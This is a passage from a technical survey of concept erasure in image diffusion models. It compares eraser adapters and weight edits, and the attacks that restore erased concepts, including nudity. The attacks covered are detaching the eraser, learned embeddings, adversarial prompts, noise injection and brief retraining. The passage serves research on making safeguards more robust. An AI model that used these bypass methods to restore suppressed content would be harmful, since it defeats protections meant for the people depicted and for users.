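and keep the gate at 1. Suppose that the input $(1,0)$ stands for the erased concept and $(0,1)$ for something worth keeping. The original layer turns $(1,0)$ into $(2,0)$, the correction contributes $(-2,0)$, and the sum is $(0,0)$, so the concept is silent. For $(0,1)$ the correction is zero and the output stays at $(0,1)$. Detaching $BA$ restores $(2,0)$ at once, because the 2 was in the file all along.

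Developers who publish frozen weights with a separate eraser attached have published the original checkpoint, even if they planned to keep it private. Putting both in one file changes little, since the code that runs the model has to treat $W$ and $BA$ as distinct parts.

#### SPM

Lyu and colleagues built the simplest version, which they call a concept-semipermeable membrane, or SPM. The correction in each layer has rank one, so a pair of vectors replaces the two matrices:

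$$y=Wx+\gamma(p)\,(v_{\text{reg}}^{T}x)\,v_{\text{sig}}$$

The vector $v_{\text{sig}}$ is the erasing signal, and the product $v_{\text{reg}}^{T}x$ determines how strongly the layer adds it. An SPM enlarges the model by about 0.05 percent. Its training target is similar to ESD's, except that it steers the concept towards a chosen substitute. To protect other concepts, training also samples other points in the embedding space, favouring those far from the erased concept, and penalises any change in the denoiser's prediction there.

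The gate $\gamma(p)$ is either the cosine similarity between the prompt $p$ and the concept's name or the share of the name's tokens that occur in the prompt, whichever is larger. The token share helps with long prompts. For a description of a swirling night sky over a village in Van Gogh's style, the similarity is only 0.46, but the prompt contains the whole name, so the gate opens fully.

When Lyu and colleagues erased Snoopy, the SPM preserved neighbouring characters far better than ESD did. They measured the change with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two sets of images and is zero when their statistics match. For pictures of Mickey Mouse, the distance from the original model's output was 28 with the SPM and 129 with ESD. However, ESD erased Snoopy more thoroughly, lowering the CLIP score for Snoopy from 74 to 45, while the SPM lowered it to 55. An SPM trained only on the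 word "nudity" reduced NudeNet's detections on the I2P prompts by 85.3 percent.

#### Receler

Huang and colleagues place a small eraser after each cross-attention layer of the denoiser and add its output to the layer's own. Together, the erasers have 0.37 percent as many parameters as the U-Net. The researchers train the erasers on ESD's target, but limit them to the part of the picture where the denoiser's attention to the concept's name is strong. They also use adversarial training, which alternates between searching for a learned embedding that brings the concept back and training the erasers to resist it.

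Huang and colleagues tested the result with attack prompts from two methods, one that optimises prompts using a diffusion model and one that builds them from CLIP alone. The table gives the percentage of images that still showed the erased concept.

| Safeguard | Objects, optimised prompts | Nudity, optimised prompts | Violence, CLIP-based prompts | Nudity, CLIP-based prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
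| SLD (guidance) | 60.5 | 56.3 | 80.4 | 86.3 |
| ESD (weights) | 48.1 | 54.3 | 86.0 | 55.8 |
| UCE (weights) | 53.8 | 51.9 | 76.8 | 49.5 |
| Receler (adapter) | 13.7 | 31.2 | 59.2 | 1.1 |

Receler is the strongest of the four on this test, although violence still appeared in more than half of the images. Its advantage comes more from its training than from its adapter. With paraphrased prompts, a detector found the erased object in 39.4 percent of images when Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model on the basic target, and in 34.9 percent when they trained only the erasers. Adding adversarial training lowered the rate to 20.9 percent, and also restricting the erasers to the relevant region lowered it to 17.6 percent. Adversarial training does not require separate parameters.

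#### Concept Pinpoint Eraser

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate*, give a mathematical reason for using a gate. Suppose that an edit adds a fixed matrix $\Delta W$ to a key or value projection, and that the token embeddings $e$ of some unrelated concept scatter around an average $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate. In this simple case, the average squared change in the layer's output for that concept is

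$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta W e\|^2=\sigma^2\|\Delta W\|_F^2+\|\Delta W\mu\|^2$$

where $\|\Delta W\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $\Delta W$. A developer can choose an edit that nearly cancels the second term, by protecting the average embedding. The first term grows with the size of the edit, whichever concept the developer wants to protect. An edit large enough to erase the target may therefore disturb many other things.

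Concept Pinpoint Eraser (CPE) makes the correction depend on the whole prompt. If $E$ is the matrix of all the prompt's token embeddings, the layer computes

$$WE+BA\,E\,f(E)$$

The function $f$ compares the tokens with one another, as an attention layer does, and then uses a sigmoid to set how much correction each token receives. The comparison matters for names, because an eraser for Bill Clinton should act on his name but not on Bill Murray's, and both contain the token "Bill". When a developer installs erasers for several people, each token receives only the correction whose gate has the highest value. CPE also trains against embeddings optimized to bring the concept back.

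#### GLoCE

Gated Low-Rank Adaptation for Concept Erasure, or GLoCE, puts the gate on the picture. Lee, Lim and Chun (2025), in *Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, wanted to erase one person from a picture of two people without spoiling the other. Their module acts on $X$, a vector that a layer has computed for one small region of the unfinished picture:

$$f(X)=(1-s(X))\,X+s(X)\,(P^*X+b^*)$$

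The module leaves the vector unchanged when the gate $s(X)$ is near 0 and replaces it with $P^*X+b^*$ when the gate is near 1. The replacement lacks the main directions associated with the target and resembles a substitute such as "a person". To set the gate, the developer generates a few pictures of the target and of similar people, finds the directions in which the target differs from celebrities in general, and chooses a threshold that the similar people rarely pass. The developer calculates all the parameters directly from these samples, without training.

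Lee, Lim and Chun used GLoCE, a gated module, to erase 50 celebrities, then generated images from prompts that each named one erased and one preserved person. A detector recognised the erased person 1.2 percent of the time and the preserved person 95.2 percent. With MACE, which combines a LoRA for each erased concept and has no gate, the rates were 9.5 and 81.8 percent. GLoCE also reduced nudity detections on I2P from 743 to 8. With the module left in place, the CLIP-based attack that Huang and colleagues had used on Receler never brought nudity back, but another prompt attack succeeded in 39.4 percent of attempts.

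#### Removing the eraser

In the CPE paper, Lee, Lim and colleagues write that guidance methods "can be bypassed by disabling them", and the GLoCE paper makes the same criticism of guidance and output filters. In an open-weight release, this criticism applies equally to the CPE and GLoCE modules. The GLoCE formula returns $X$ when its gate is zero, and a program gets the same result by never loading the module.

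*SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to all methods that rely on external modules or changes to sampling, calling them "fragile in open-source settings". SPEED is a rival method that edits the weights directly, so its developers have an interest in the comparison, but the algebra supports their objection. Receler and CPE were trained to withstand hostile prompts, and Receler resists them much better than ESD or UCE does. But anyone who controls the code can remove the eraser and recover the original layer exactly, which even a successful prompt attack rarely achieves.

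### Merging an adapter into the weights

Merging closes this route. If the gate is always 1, the developer can publish only the sum of the two matrices. In the example above, this is

$$W+BA=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The merged model behaves just as the original did with the adapter attached, but it has no separate adapter that a user could detach. Nobody can recover the original 2 from the merged file alone, because an original entry of 5 with a correction of $-5$ would have left the same zero, as would any other pair that cancels. Someone who has only that file must find the original value elsewhere or train the model to produce something like it.

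In a real network, the concept may survive in layers that the adapter never touched, such as those that draw textures or bodies, and further training can use what is left there. An attacker also has no reason to reconstruct $W$ if the original checkpoint is public. If it is private, $W$ can sometimes be recovered from other copies. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, recovered a model's original weights from several versions that had each been fine-tuned from it with low-rank adapters. Their result suggests that a developer who keeps an original private should be wary of publishing several versions of it with different erasure adapters merged in.

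An adapter whose gate depends on the input cannot be merged exactly into the weights. For example, with the same $W$ and $BA$, suppose the gate opens only when the first number in the input is larger than the second. The input $(1,0)$ opens the gate and gives $(0,0)$, while $(0,1)$ leaves it closed and gives $(0,1)$. A single matrix that reproduces both outputs must map the sum of the inputs, $(1,1)$, to the sum of the outputs, $(0,1)$. But $(1,1)$ leaves the gate closed, so the gated layer returns $Wx=(2,1)$, and no single matrix can match it on all three inputs.

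To merge such an eraser, a developer has to fix the gate at a constant value or train ordinary weights to approximate it. An SPM with its gate fixed at 1 is an ordinary rank-one correction and merges easily, but with the gate in use, the required matrix changes from prompt to prompt. Lee, Lim and Chun tested GLoCE without its gate on 50 erased celebrities. Recognition of the erased celebrities fell slightly, from 1.2 to 0.7 percent, but recognition of the people meant to be preserved fell from 95.2 to 74.8 percent. These methods get their selectivity from the gate, which must stay separate, so a developer who wants an eraser that users can't detach has to give up some selectivity.

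### The case for separate adapters

An operator who controls the code has good reasons to keep the adapter separate. For example, if the eraser turns out to damage other pictures, the operator can remove it and immediately restore the previous model. With ESD and UCE, the operator can do this only with a saved copy of the earlier weights.

A service can also combine adapters, installing one SPM for nudity and another for Van Gogh, then adding a third when a new complaint arrives. Huang and colleagues average the outputs of separately trained Receler erasers, so they can choose which concepts to block without retraining. Keeping the base weights fixed also limits the damage to other concepts as the number of erased concepts grows. When Lyu and colleagues erased Snoopy, Mickey and Spongebob together, pictures of Pikachu shifted by a distance of 33 with SPMs and 137 with ESD.

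How much computing time SPMs save depends on the number of models. For one concept and one model, an SPM takes 1.2 hours to train on a data-centre graphics processor, while ESD takes 0.7. But Lyu and colleagues train each SPM once and then attach it to other models. They estimate that erasing 20 concepts from five models and generating 60 pictures with each would take 24.5 hours with SPMs and about 70 with ESD. However, each SPM adds about 0.15 seconds to a picture that would otherwise take 3 seconds, so installing 20 doubles the time per picture.

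Adapters have so far transferred best between closely related models. Lyu and colleagues trained SPMs on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and attached them, without retraining, to version 1.5 and to three popular models made by hobbyists. The vectors fit because these models have layers of the same dimensions. A model with a different design needs new adapters, possibly attached in different places. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) points out that in FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, UCE's cross-attention edits have to go into the layers that first process the text. Lee, Lim and Chun did apply GLoCE to a different design, the transformer Stable Diffusion 3, and removed one of two celebrities from a picture while largely preserving the other.

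## What remains after the weights are edited, and what restores it

ESD and UCE edit the denoiser's own weights, so a user has no separate part to detach. But the concept may survive the edit, because a denoiser spreads what it learned about churches or faces over many layers, and the edit may block only the usual way of reaching it. To find what is left, some researchers keep the weights fixed and search for an input that brings the concept back, while others train the edited model further and measure how much returns.

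### Two accounts of erasure

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) describes two ways an edit could stop a model from drawing parachutes. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit keeps the word "parachute" in a prompt from steering the denoiser towards parachutes. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes pictures of parachutes unlikely whatever the prompt.

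The guidance formula shows where these accounts differ. A guided model draws an image $x$ with a probability roughly proportional to

$$P(x)\,P(c\,|\,x)^{\alpha}$$

Here $P(x)$ is the probability of the image without any prompt, $P(c\,|\,x)$ measures how well the image fits the prompt $c$, and $\alpha$ is the guidance scale. The denoiser's unprompted prediction corresponds to $P(x)$, and the change the prompt makes to that prediction corresponds to $P(c\,|\,x)$. Avoidance changes $P(c\,|\,x)$ for the erased name and leaves $P(x)$ unchanged, whereas removal lowers $P(x)$ for every image that shows the concept.

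Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of a parachute are 1 to 10,000 without a prompt, and that the word "parachute" multiplies them by 50,000, to 5 to 1. An edit of the avoiding kind might cut the word's multiplier to 1, so that it has no effect, but any other input that still multiplies the odds by 50,000 would bring parachutes back in five pictures out of six. If the edit instead lowered the unprompted odds to 1 in 10 billion, the same multiplier would raise them only to 5 in a million, and rewording the prompt would hardly help bring parachutes back.

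The accounts also differ about what the model should draw in place of the concept. If guidance still steers the model towards parachutes but the edit has made such pictures unlikely, the model should consistently draw something similar. Lu and colleagues edited models at increasing strengths and measured how far the average CLIP embedding of the pictures moved from its original position. With gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the concept less likely, the distance grew steadily with the strength of the edit, and the model often converged on one substitute. With ESD, the pictures varied more, and strengthening the edit changed them less and less. Lu and colleagues treat this test as a supplement to the others because an edit that only misdirects guidance can also produce a consistent substitute.

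### Searching with the weights fixed

The clearest measure of what survives ESD and UCE comes from Pham and colleagues, who searched for learned embeddings that could replace an erased object's name in the prompt. Across ten objects, ResNet-50 recognised the named object in an average of 77.9 percent of the original model's pictures. After ESD, it recognised the object in 0.2 percent of pictures when the prompt used the name and 60.1 percent when a learned embedding replaced it. For UCE, the figures were 2.9 and 59.4 percent. The same kind of search worked much worse for concepts that a model had hardly seen in training, so most of this recovery probably came from the weights.

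The averages hide large differences between objects. On models erased with ESD, learned embeddings raised the recognition rate to 87.4 percent for churches but only 28.6 percent for golf balls. Results for Forget-Me-Not, another fine-tuning method, varied even more. The search never recovered a church or an English springer from its models, but it recovered parachutes in 93.4 percent of pictures. A developer who tested only churches and English springers might have concluded that Forget-Me-Not removes concepts.

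Lu and colleagues tested more methods and added searches that don't rely on learned embeddings. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4, with ten objects and three artistic styles. Besides UCE, gradient ascent and the two forms of ESD, they included three methods:

- RECE repeats an edit like UCE's on any embeddings that still bring the concept back.
- Task Vector fine-tunes the model towards the concept, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.
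- STEREO searches for adversarial prompts and then fine-tunes the model against them.

The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column gives recognition of unrelated concepts, which should stay high.

| Method | Concept's name | Learned embedding | Adversarial prompt | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
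| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

All seven methods look successful when the prompt is the concept's name, and their results differ by less than 5 points. Learned embeddings bring the concept back between 0.6 and 71.2 percent of the time, depending on the method. Testing a method with a single attack is not enough, because adversarial prompts succeeded against RECE only 7.2 percent of the time but learned embeddings succeeded 58.2 percent.

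The noise test needs neither optimisation nor example pictures. The program adds extra noise to the unfinished picture after each denoising step. If the edit has only steered denoising away from parachutes, this noise may allow them to appear again. With the ordinary prompt and added noise, ESD-x produced the erased concept in 30.7 percent of cases. Part of the increase may reflect extra attempts, because Lu and colleagues ran the test several times and kept the picture that CLIP scored closest to the concept. Even so, for a few prompts the noise brought back concepts from gradient-ascent and STEREO models after both optimised searches had failed.

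The three most resistant methods also did the most damage to unrelated concepts, which were recognisable in 52 to 60 percent of their images, compared with 70 to 75 percent for the other four methods. Some of the resistance may come from this general damage, because a model that draws everything badly will also draw the erased concept badly. Damage can't explain all of it, since the gradient-ascent models still drew recognisable unrelated concepts about half the time but almost never drew the erased one from a learned embedding.

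Lu and colleagues conclude in their summary of the published version that most existing methods steer the model away from a concept without removing what the model learned about it. The ESD and UCE results support this conclusion well, but the gradient ascent results show only that these particular searches rarely worked.

### How much comes from the input

Some tests give the erased model a partly generated picture of the concept it is supposed to have forgotten. In one, Lu and colleagues let the original model run the first five or ten of fifty denoising steps, then had the erased model finish the picture. After ten steps by the original, a classifier recognised the concept in 62.1 percent of pictures finished by UCE models. For STEREO models, the rate rose from 3.2 percent after five original steps to 21.2 percent after ten. Some of that rise must come from the original model's five extra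 steps rather than from knowledge that STEREO left behind. But ten original steps are not enough by themselves to make the concept appear, because gradient-ascent models given the same start produced it in only 3.2 percent of pictures.

Another test covers the middle of a picture and has the erased model fill it in. The classifier still recognised the concept in 61.7 to 69.1 percent of the results, close to the original model's 77.7 percent, but those results included the uncovered surroundings. CLIP scores for the filled region alone separate the methods better, ranging from 22.7 for STEREO to 26.9 for UCE, against 29.5 for the original. Task Vector, which had resisted learned embeddings, scored 25.9 and still filled in recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*.

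The published version of the study adds a small classifier trained to detect the concept in unfinished pictures. At each step, the program adjusts the latent to raise the classifier's score. Lu and colleagues report that this revealed traces of the concept in models that had withstood other tests. But the classifier has learned the concept, so its guidance may supply some of what appears in the picture.

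*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly how much the input contributes. Its attack, IVO, changes the starting noise but not the prompt. It computes the noise from a real picture of the concept, then adjusts it until the erased model's predictions resemble the original model's. On models erased with ESD, the attack succeeded in 95.4 percent of attempts. It still succeeded in 60.8 percent when it began from random noise instead of the picture.

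Even the lower figure needs careful interpretation, because IVO generates 30 pictures per attempt and counts the attempt as a success if the detector finds the concept in any of them. If an erased model showed a concept in 5 percent of its ordinary pictures, at least one of 30 independent pictures would show it about 79 percent of the time. The pictures in an IVO attempt aren't independent, so this calculation doesn't predict IVO's results, but it shows why a 60 percent success rate for IVO can't be compared with a 60 percent recognition rate for single pictures.

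### Training against hostile inputs

AdvUnlearn, like STEREO, trains the model against hostile prompts. Li and colleagues tested both methods and seven others against five attacks, using six concepts and Stable Diffusion 1.4. UnlearnDiffAtk, which optimises extra words at the start of the prompt, succeeded in 89.5 percent of attempts on UCE and 58.1 percent on ESD, but in only about 25 percent each on AdvUnlearn and STEREO.

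This resistance carried over only partly to other kinds of input. RECALL, an attack that optimises an image given to the model along with the prompt, succeeded in 62.1 percent of attempts on AdvUnlearn and 50.2 percent on STEREO. Results also depend heavily on the strength of the attack. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk both search for prompts, but across the nine erasure methods P4D's success rate averaged 7.3 percent and UnlearnDiffAtk's averaged 52.2 percent, so a developer who tested only against P4D would have found almost every method robust.

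Some methods seek robustness without this adversarial training. In *BARRIER*, Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues (2026) first identify the range of internal activations that the erased concept produces in a layer. They then penalise changes to the layer's output in the neighbouring ranges, so that a strong edit does less damage elsewhere. They claim the best resistance on two of three attacks, but only among methods without adversarial training.

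Li and colleagues propose a method called CeFlune. It records how each linear layer responds to the concept's name over all the denoising steps, does the same for an empty prompt, and selects the layers whose two records don't correlate. The developer then fine-tunes only those layers. To erase parachutes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, CeFlune changed six layers, which hold about 1 percent of the model's parameters. The five attacks had an average success rate of 23.7 percent against it, the lowest of the nine methods, compared with 28.1 percent for STEREO and 30.1 percent for AdvUnlearn.

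All these attacks leave the weights fixed, and CeFlune's resistance to them did not carry over to retraining.

### Retraining on the erased concept

In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) erased ten objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then briefly retrained the erased models in two ways. They describe both methods as deliberately simple diagnostic tests, not designed to maximise recovery. The first uses DreamBooth, which teaches a model a new subject from a small set of pictures by linking them to a rare word. It also trains on general pictures of the same broad class so that the model keeps its other abilities. The second, which they call ESD-Attack, reverses ESD's training target so that training pushes the model towards the concept.

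ResNet-50 recognised the objects in the following percentages of pictures, averaged over the ten:

| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | After ESD-Attack | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.88 | 0.48 | 76.68 | 46.98 |
| UCE | 74.88 | 11.24 | 48.80 | 58.25 |

ESD had reduced recognition of the objects to almost nothing, and a short run of ESD-Attack raised it to slightly above the original level. DreamBooth recovered less from the ESD models and more from the UCE models. Liu and Zhang timed both procedures on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. DreamBooth took 245 seconds on average and ESD-Attack took 369.

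Those times show that the training is quick, but they are a poor measure of how long a concept takes to return. Liu and Zhang timed the recovery of the cassette player, which ResNet-50 recognised in only 6.75 percent of the original model's pictures, so by this measure there was little to restore. A better test would use an object that the original model draws well, such as the French horn, and record how recognition rises during training.

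It also matters where ESD-Attack gets its training signal. Liu and Zhang describe the signal in one place as internal to the erased model, but that is unlikely, because after ESD the concept's name shifts the erased model's prediction away from the concept. Training the model to follow that shift would deepen the erasure. The near-perfect recovery makes sense if the signal came from the original weights, as the notation in their formula suggests. In that case the erased model was trained to match the original model, and the 76.68 percent would be weak evidence about how much of the concept remained after ESD.

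Recognition of golf balls erased with UCE fell from 68.5 percent to 15 percent after DreamBooth retraining that was supposed to restore them. For paintings, Liu and Zhang measured the CLIP similarity between each picture and a description of the style. Averaged over five painters, the original model scored 0.219, the ESD models 0.093, and the same ESD models after DreamBooth 0.666. The score for Caravaggio reached 0.971, more than four times the original's. Liu and Zhang interpret such results as restoration beyond the original level. But an erased model can't have retained more of Caravaggio than the original contained, so most of that score must come from the training pictures or from how the score responds to them.

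Li and colleagues compared six erasure methods under the same retraining. They erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4, froze each erased model and trained a new LoRA adapter on pictures in his style that the original model had generated. They report the erasure rate, the share of pictures for which Van Gogh is not among a classifier's top ten predictions.

After 100 training steps, AdvUnlearn still had an erasure rate of 72.5 percent, down from 92. ESD, SPM, UCE and ConceptPrune, a method that deletes selected weights, had rates between 1.5 and 18.5 percent. ESD had started at 90 percent, but UCE had started at only 43.5, so its rate had less room to fall. CeFlune, which had the best average resistance to hostile inputs, fell the furthest, from 99 percent to 6.5 after 50 steps and to zero after 100. Li and colleagues present the quick recovery of erased concepts as potentially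 useful when the reason for erasing a concept no longer applies.

AdvUnlearn's result is the most encouraging in the comparison, though it may depend on where the edit was made. Liu and Zhang list AdvUnlearn among the methods that change the text encoder, whereas Li and colleagues trained their adapters inside the denoiser. If the edit lies entirely in the text encoder, the denoiser is unchanged, and the adapter had to learn to produce Van Gogh's style from altered embeddings of his name. That could well take longer than reversing an edit in the denoiser, so a slower recovery would not mean that the denoiser had lost the style. The text encoder is also a separate component, so the objection to detachable safeguards would apply to it too.

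Using the original model as a teacher, Tae and colleagues raised the average rate of strict nudity detections from under 10 percent to 50.47 percent on FLUX.1-dev and 40.29 percent on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

### Relearning or learning for the first time

Further training can revive a concept that the weights still contain, but it can also teach a model a new one. Hobbyists use DreamBooth and LoRA to add their own pets and faces, which no public model had learned. So if an erased model draws churches after being trained on pictures of them, that alone doesn't show that it had retained the concept. A model that had never seen a church might have learned to draw them as quickly.

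Liu and Zhang's formal argument does not distinguish recovering an erased concept from learning it for the first time. They state that a concept was not genuinely removed if a small change to the weights, together with some change to the prompt, raises its probability above zero. A model that never learned the concept would also fail this test if brief training could teach it. The limit on a small change must therefore be set relative to how much the weights would have to change for such a model to learn the concept.

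Suppose that $T_{\text{erased}}$ is the amount of training an erased model needs before a classifier recognises the concept in, say, half its pictures. Let $T_{\text{new}}$ be the amount that a comparable model needs if it never learned the concept, with the same pictures and the same training method. The saving is then

$$S=1-\frac{T_{\text{erased}}}{T_{\text{new}}}$$

If the erased model needs 20 steps and a model new to the concept needs 200, the saving is 0.9, which is strong evidence that the edit only suppressed the concept. If both need 200, the saving is zero and the training provides no evidence that anything remained. A negative saving would mean that the erased model learns the concept more slowly than the new learner, which is the goal of training designed to resist relearning.

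Of the studies described here, only Pham and colleagues compare erased concepts with concepts a model had not learned, and they do so for learned embeddings with the weights fixed. Neither Liu and Zhang nor Li and colleagues make this comparison for retraining. Their results show that a person with suitable pictures, or with the original model, can make an erased model produce the concept again within minutes or a hundred steps, but not how much of that speed is due to what the erasure left behind.

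The omission is understandable, because the comparison is hard to make on a large model. A developer would have to train a second Stable Diffusion without any images of churches or any Van Gogh paintings, which would cost far more than most research groups can afford. It would also be hard to decide what to leave out. Many artists imitate Van Gogh, so a model trained without his paintings would still learn much of his style from theirs. Miksa and colleagues describe a model trained from scratch on only the retained data as the gold standard for unlearning.

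Two cheaper comparisons are possible. Researchers could train pairs of small models, as Pham and colleagues did with handwritten digits, and measure retraining as well as embeddings. Or they could teach the erased model an invented object or an unpublished artist's style alongside the erased concept and compare how soon each appears in its images. The new subject would have to be about as hard to draw as the erased one, which is difficult to guarantee for one pair but easier to approximate with many.

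For an attacker the distinction hardly matters, because the training produces the pictures either way. It does matter for judging how far better erasure could help. In the terms used earlier, the cost of restoring a concept can't exceed the cost of teaching it from the beginning, unless the developer also makes the model harder to train:

$$C_{\text{restore}}\le C_{\text{teach}}$$

If a concept were completely removed, relearning it would take as much effort as teaching the model a new one. Protection could then improve only by raising $C_{\text{teach}}$, which tools such as DreamBooth keep lowering. Liu and Zhang call this a potential paradox, because one line of research tries to remove concepts from image models while another makes them easier to add. For ESD and UCE, it is unknown how much less effort attackers need to relearn an erased concept than to teach a new one, because none of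 these studies measured $T_{\text{new}}$.

The distinction also matters for what a developer can truthfully promise. Someone who asks a company to erase their face may want the company's model to retain nothing of it. If the edited model could relearn the face from photographs with much less training than a model that had never learned it, that would show the company had failed. A high recovery rate after retraining would not be enough to show this, since the photographs could have taught the model the face.

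### Training on unrelated pictures

The objection about first learning doesn't apply if the training pictures don't contain the erased concept. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) used MACE to erase 1, 5, 10 or 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the models on pictures of other, randomly chosen celebrities. The fine-tuning was meant to imitate a developer who erases some people and later updates the model for another purpose, not an attacker.

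Fine-tuning brought back some of the erased celebrities, an effect Suriyakumar and colleagues call concept resurgence. In one example, the original model drew a recognisable portrait of Jennifer Aniston, the erased model did not, and the fine-tuned model did again. Some faces returned clearly, others only in part, and others not at all. Resurgence, measured with a celebrity detector, increased with the number of people erased and was most severe at 100. Since the fine-tuning pictures showed different people, the information about an erased person's features must have come from the weights.

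The return of an erased concept after training on unrelated data, called resurgence, is some of the best evidence that an edit has only suppressed the concept, even though retraining on the concept itself usually recovers far more. Li and colleagues tested only MACE, so their finding applies directly only to that erasure method. They cite a separate study by George and colleagues that also found resurgence.

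Erased objects returned less often. Suriyakumar and colleagues erased cars, ships and birds individually, and five kinds of object together, then fine-tuned on pictures of other objects. None of the erased objects appeared in the first picture generated for each prompt, which they showed without selecting examples. They measured limited resurgence over more prompts and picked out individual cases, such as a cat that reappeared after they had erased cats, trucks and three other kinds of object together.

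Their hypothesis is that the edit does not move the weights far enough from their original values. The erased model sits close to the original, and even modest fine-tuning tends to pull it back. A simplified calculation shows how pictures of other people could have this effect. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the current weights and the original ones, and suppose that the original weights were already nearly ideal for drawing the new celebrities. Close to that point, the training error is approximately

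$$L\approx L_0+\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{T}H\Delta$$

where $L_0$ is the lowest error and the matrix $H$ describes how quickly the error rises in each direction. One step of training, with step size $s$, changes the difference to

$$\Delta_{\text{new}}=(I-sH)\,\Delta$$

In any direction that affects the new pictures, each training step shrinks the edit by a fixed fraction. If the fraction is 5 percent, about 8 percent of the edit remains after 50 steps. In directions that don't affect the new pictures, $H$ is zero and the edit doesn't change. The new pictures don't include the erased person, but training on them reverses whatever part of the edit also interfered with drawing other celebrities.

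On this account, distance is only part of the explanation. The other part is how much the new pictures and the erased concept depend on the same weights. Portraits of famous people are alike in many ways, and the prompts all link a name to a face. Ships and trucks have less in common, which may be why objects returned less often. The calculation assumes that fine-tuning is short and that the original weights suited the new pictures well. Training a model to draw something quite unlike its original data could move the weights in a different direction.

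Suriyakumar and colleagues tested their hypothesis by changing how MACE makes its edit. Like UCE, MACE maps the words of a prompt about the erased concept to those of a more general prompt and includes a penalty that keeps other concepts stable. A stronger penalty keeps the weights closer to the original. It increased resurgence in the celebrity experiments, as the hypothesis predicts, but made little difference in the object experiments.

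The choice of replacement had a clearer effect. Resurgence fell sharply in both sets of experiments when the researchers mapped the erased concept to something more generic and less related, and it almost disappeared when they mapped celebrities to objects. Replacing a person with an object presumably requires a larger change to the weights than replacing them with another person, so more of the edit would survive the same amount of training. This supports the idea that how far the weights move matters, but a different replacement also changes the direction of the edit, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

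## Making restoration harder: resistant training and data filtering

Retraining can take only minutes to bring back a concept erased with ESD or UCE. Some developers try to train the weights so that retraining restores the concept slowly or damages the model's other abilities. Others keep pictures of the concept out of the original training data so that the model barely learns it.

### Hostile prompts and changed weights

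Let $h(\theta,e)$ be how strongly a model with weights $\theta$ draws the erased concept from an input $e$. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024) introduces AdvUnlearn, which tries to keep $h(\theta,e+\delta)$ low for every small adversarial change $\delta$ to the input. To resist retraining, a model must keep $h(\theta+\Delta,e)$ low for every change $\Delta$ that retraining could make to the weights. Meeting the first condition doesn't ensure the second, because the first covers only one set of weights.

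A model can block every prompt and still be easy to retrain, as an example with two weights shows. Suppose the model turns an input $x$ into the output $abx$, and an output of 1 means that it draws the concept. If $a=0$ and $b=1$, the output is zero for every $x$, so no prompt can succeed. But $b$ is intact, so training only has to change $a$. With $x=1$, a squared error of $\tfrac12(1-ab)^2$ and a step size of 0.1, gradient descent raises the output above one half in six steps.

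Real models show the same gap. In *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on harmless pictures, then generated images from the 931 sexual prompts in I2P. One set of training pictures came from DreamBench++, whose publishers certify that it contains nothing harmful. The other came from DiffusionDB, a collection of pictures made by Stable Diffusion users. The table gives the percentage of generated images in which NudeNet found sexual content. The original model's rate was 36.0%.

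| Method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 6.8 | 16.6 | 22.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8 | 10.4 | 29.8 |
| RACE | 3.1 | 12.7 | 21.7 |
| Receler | 6.3 | 14.2 | 18.3 |
| Meta-unlearning | – | 11.3 | 15.2 |
| ResAlign | 0.1 | 1.9 | 6.9 |

AdvUnlearn, RACE and Receler use adversarial training, and all three lost much of their effect. After fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, AdvUnlearn did worse than plain ESD. Li and colleagues also retrained the text encoder, which is the part AdvUnlearn edits, so their test avoids the doubt about why AdvUnlearn was slow to relearn Van Gogh's style.

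Resistance to retraining doesn't guarantee resistance to prompts. Adding meta-unlearning to RECE barely changed the success rate of a prompt attack, which fell from 64.8 to 62.7 percent. Attacks succeeded 33.9 percent of the time against ResAlign, compared with 83.1 percent against ESD and 24.6 percent against AdvUnlearn. Using ResAlign and AdvUnlearn together reduced the rate to 8.5 percent, so a developer can combine the two kinds of defence.

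### Meta-unlearning

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, simulate the attacker's training while they erase the concept. Write $L_F$ for the denoiser's error on pictures of the erased concept and $L_R$ for its error on pictures of things the model should keep. In each round, the program copies the current weights $\theta$ and trains the copy briefly on the concept. With one simulated step of size $\tau$, the copy's weights become

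$$\theta'=\theta-\tau\nabla L_F(\theta)$$

The program then measures how well the copy has relearned the concept and how much its other abilities have suffered. It adjusts the starting weights $\theta$ to minimise

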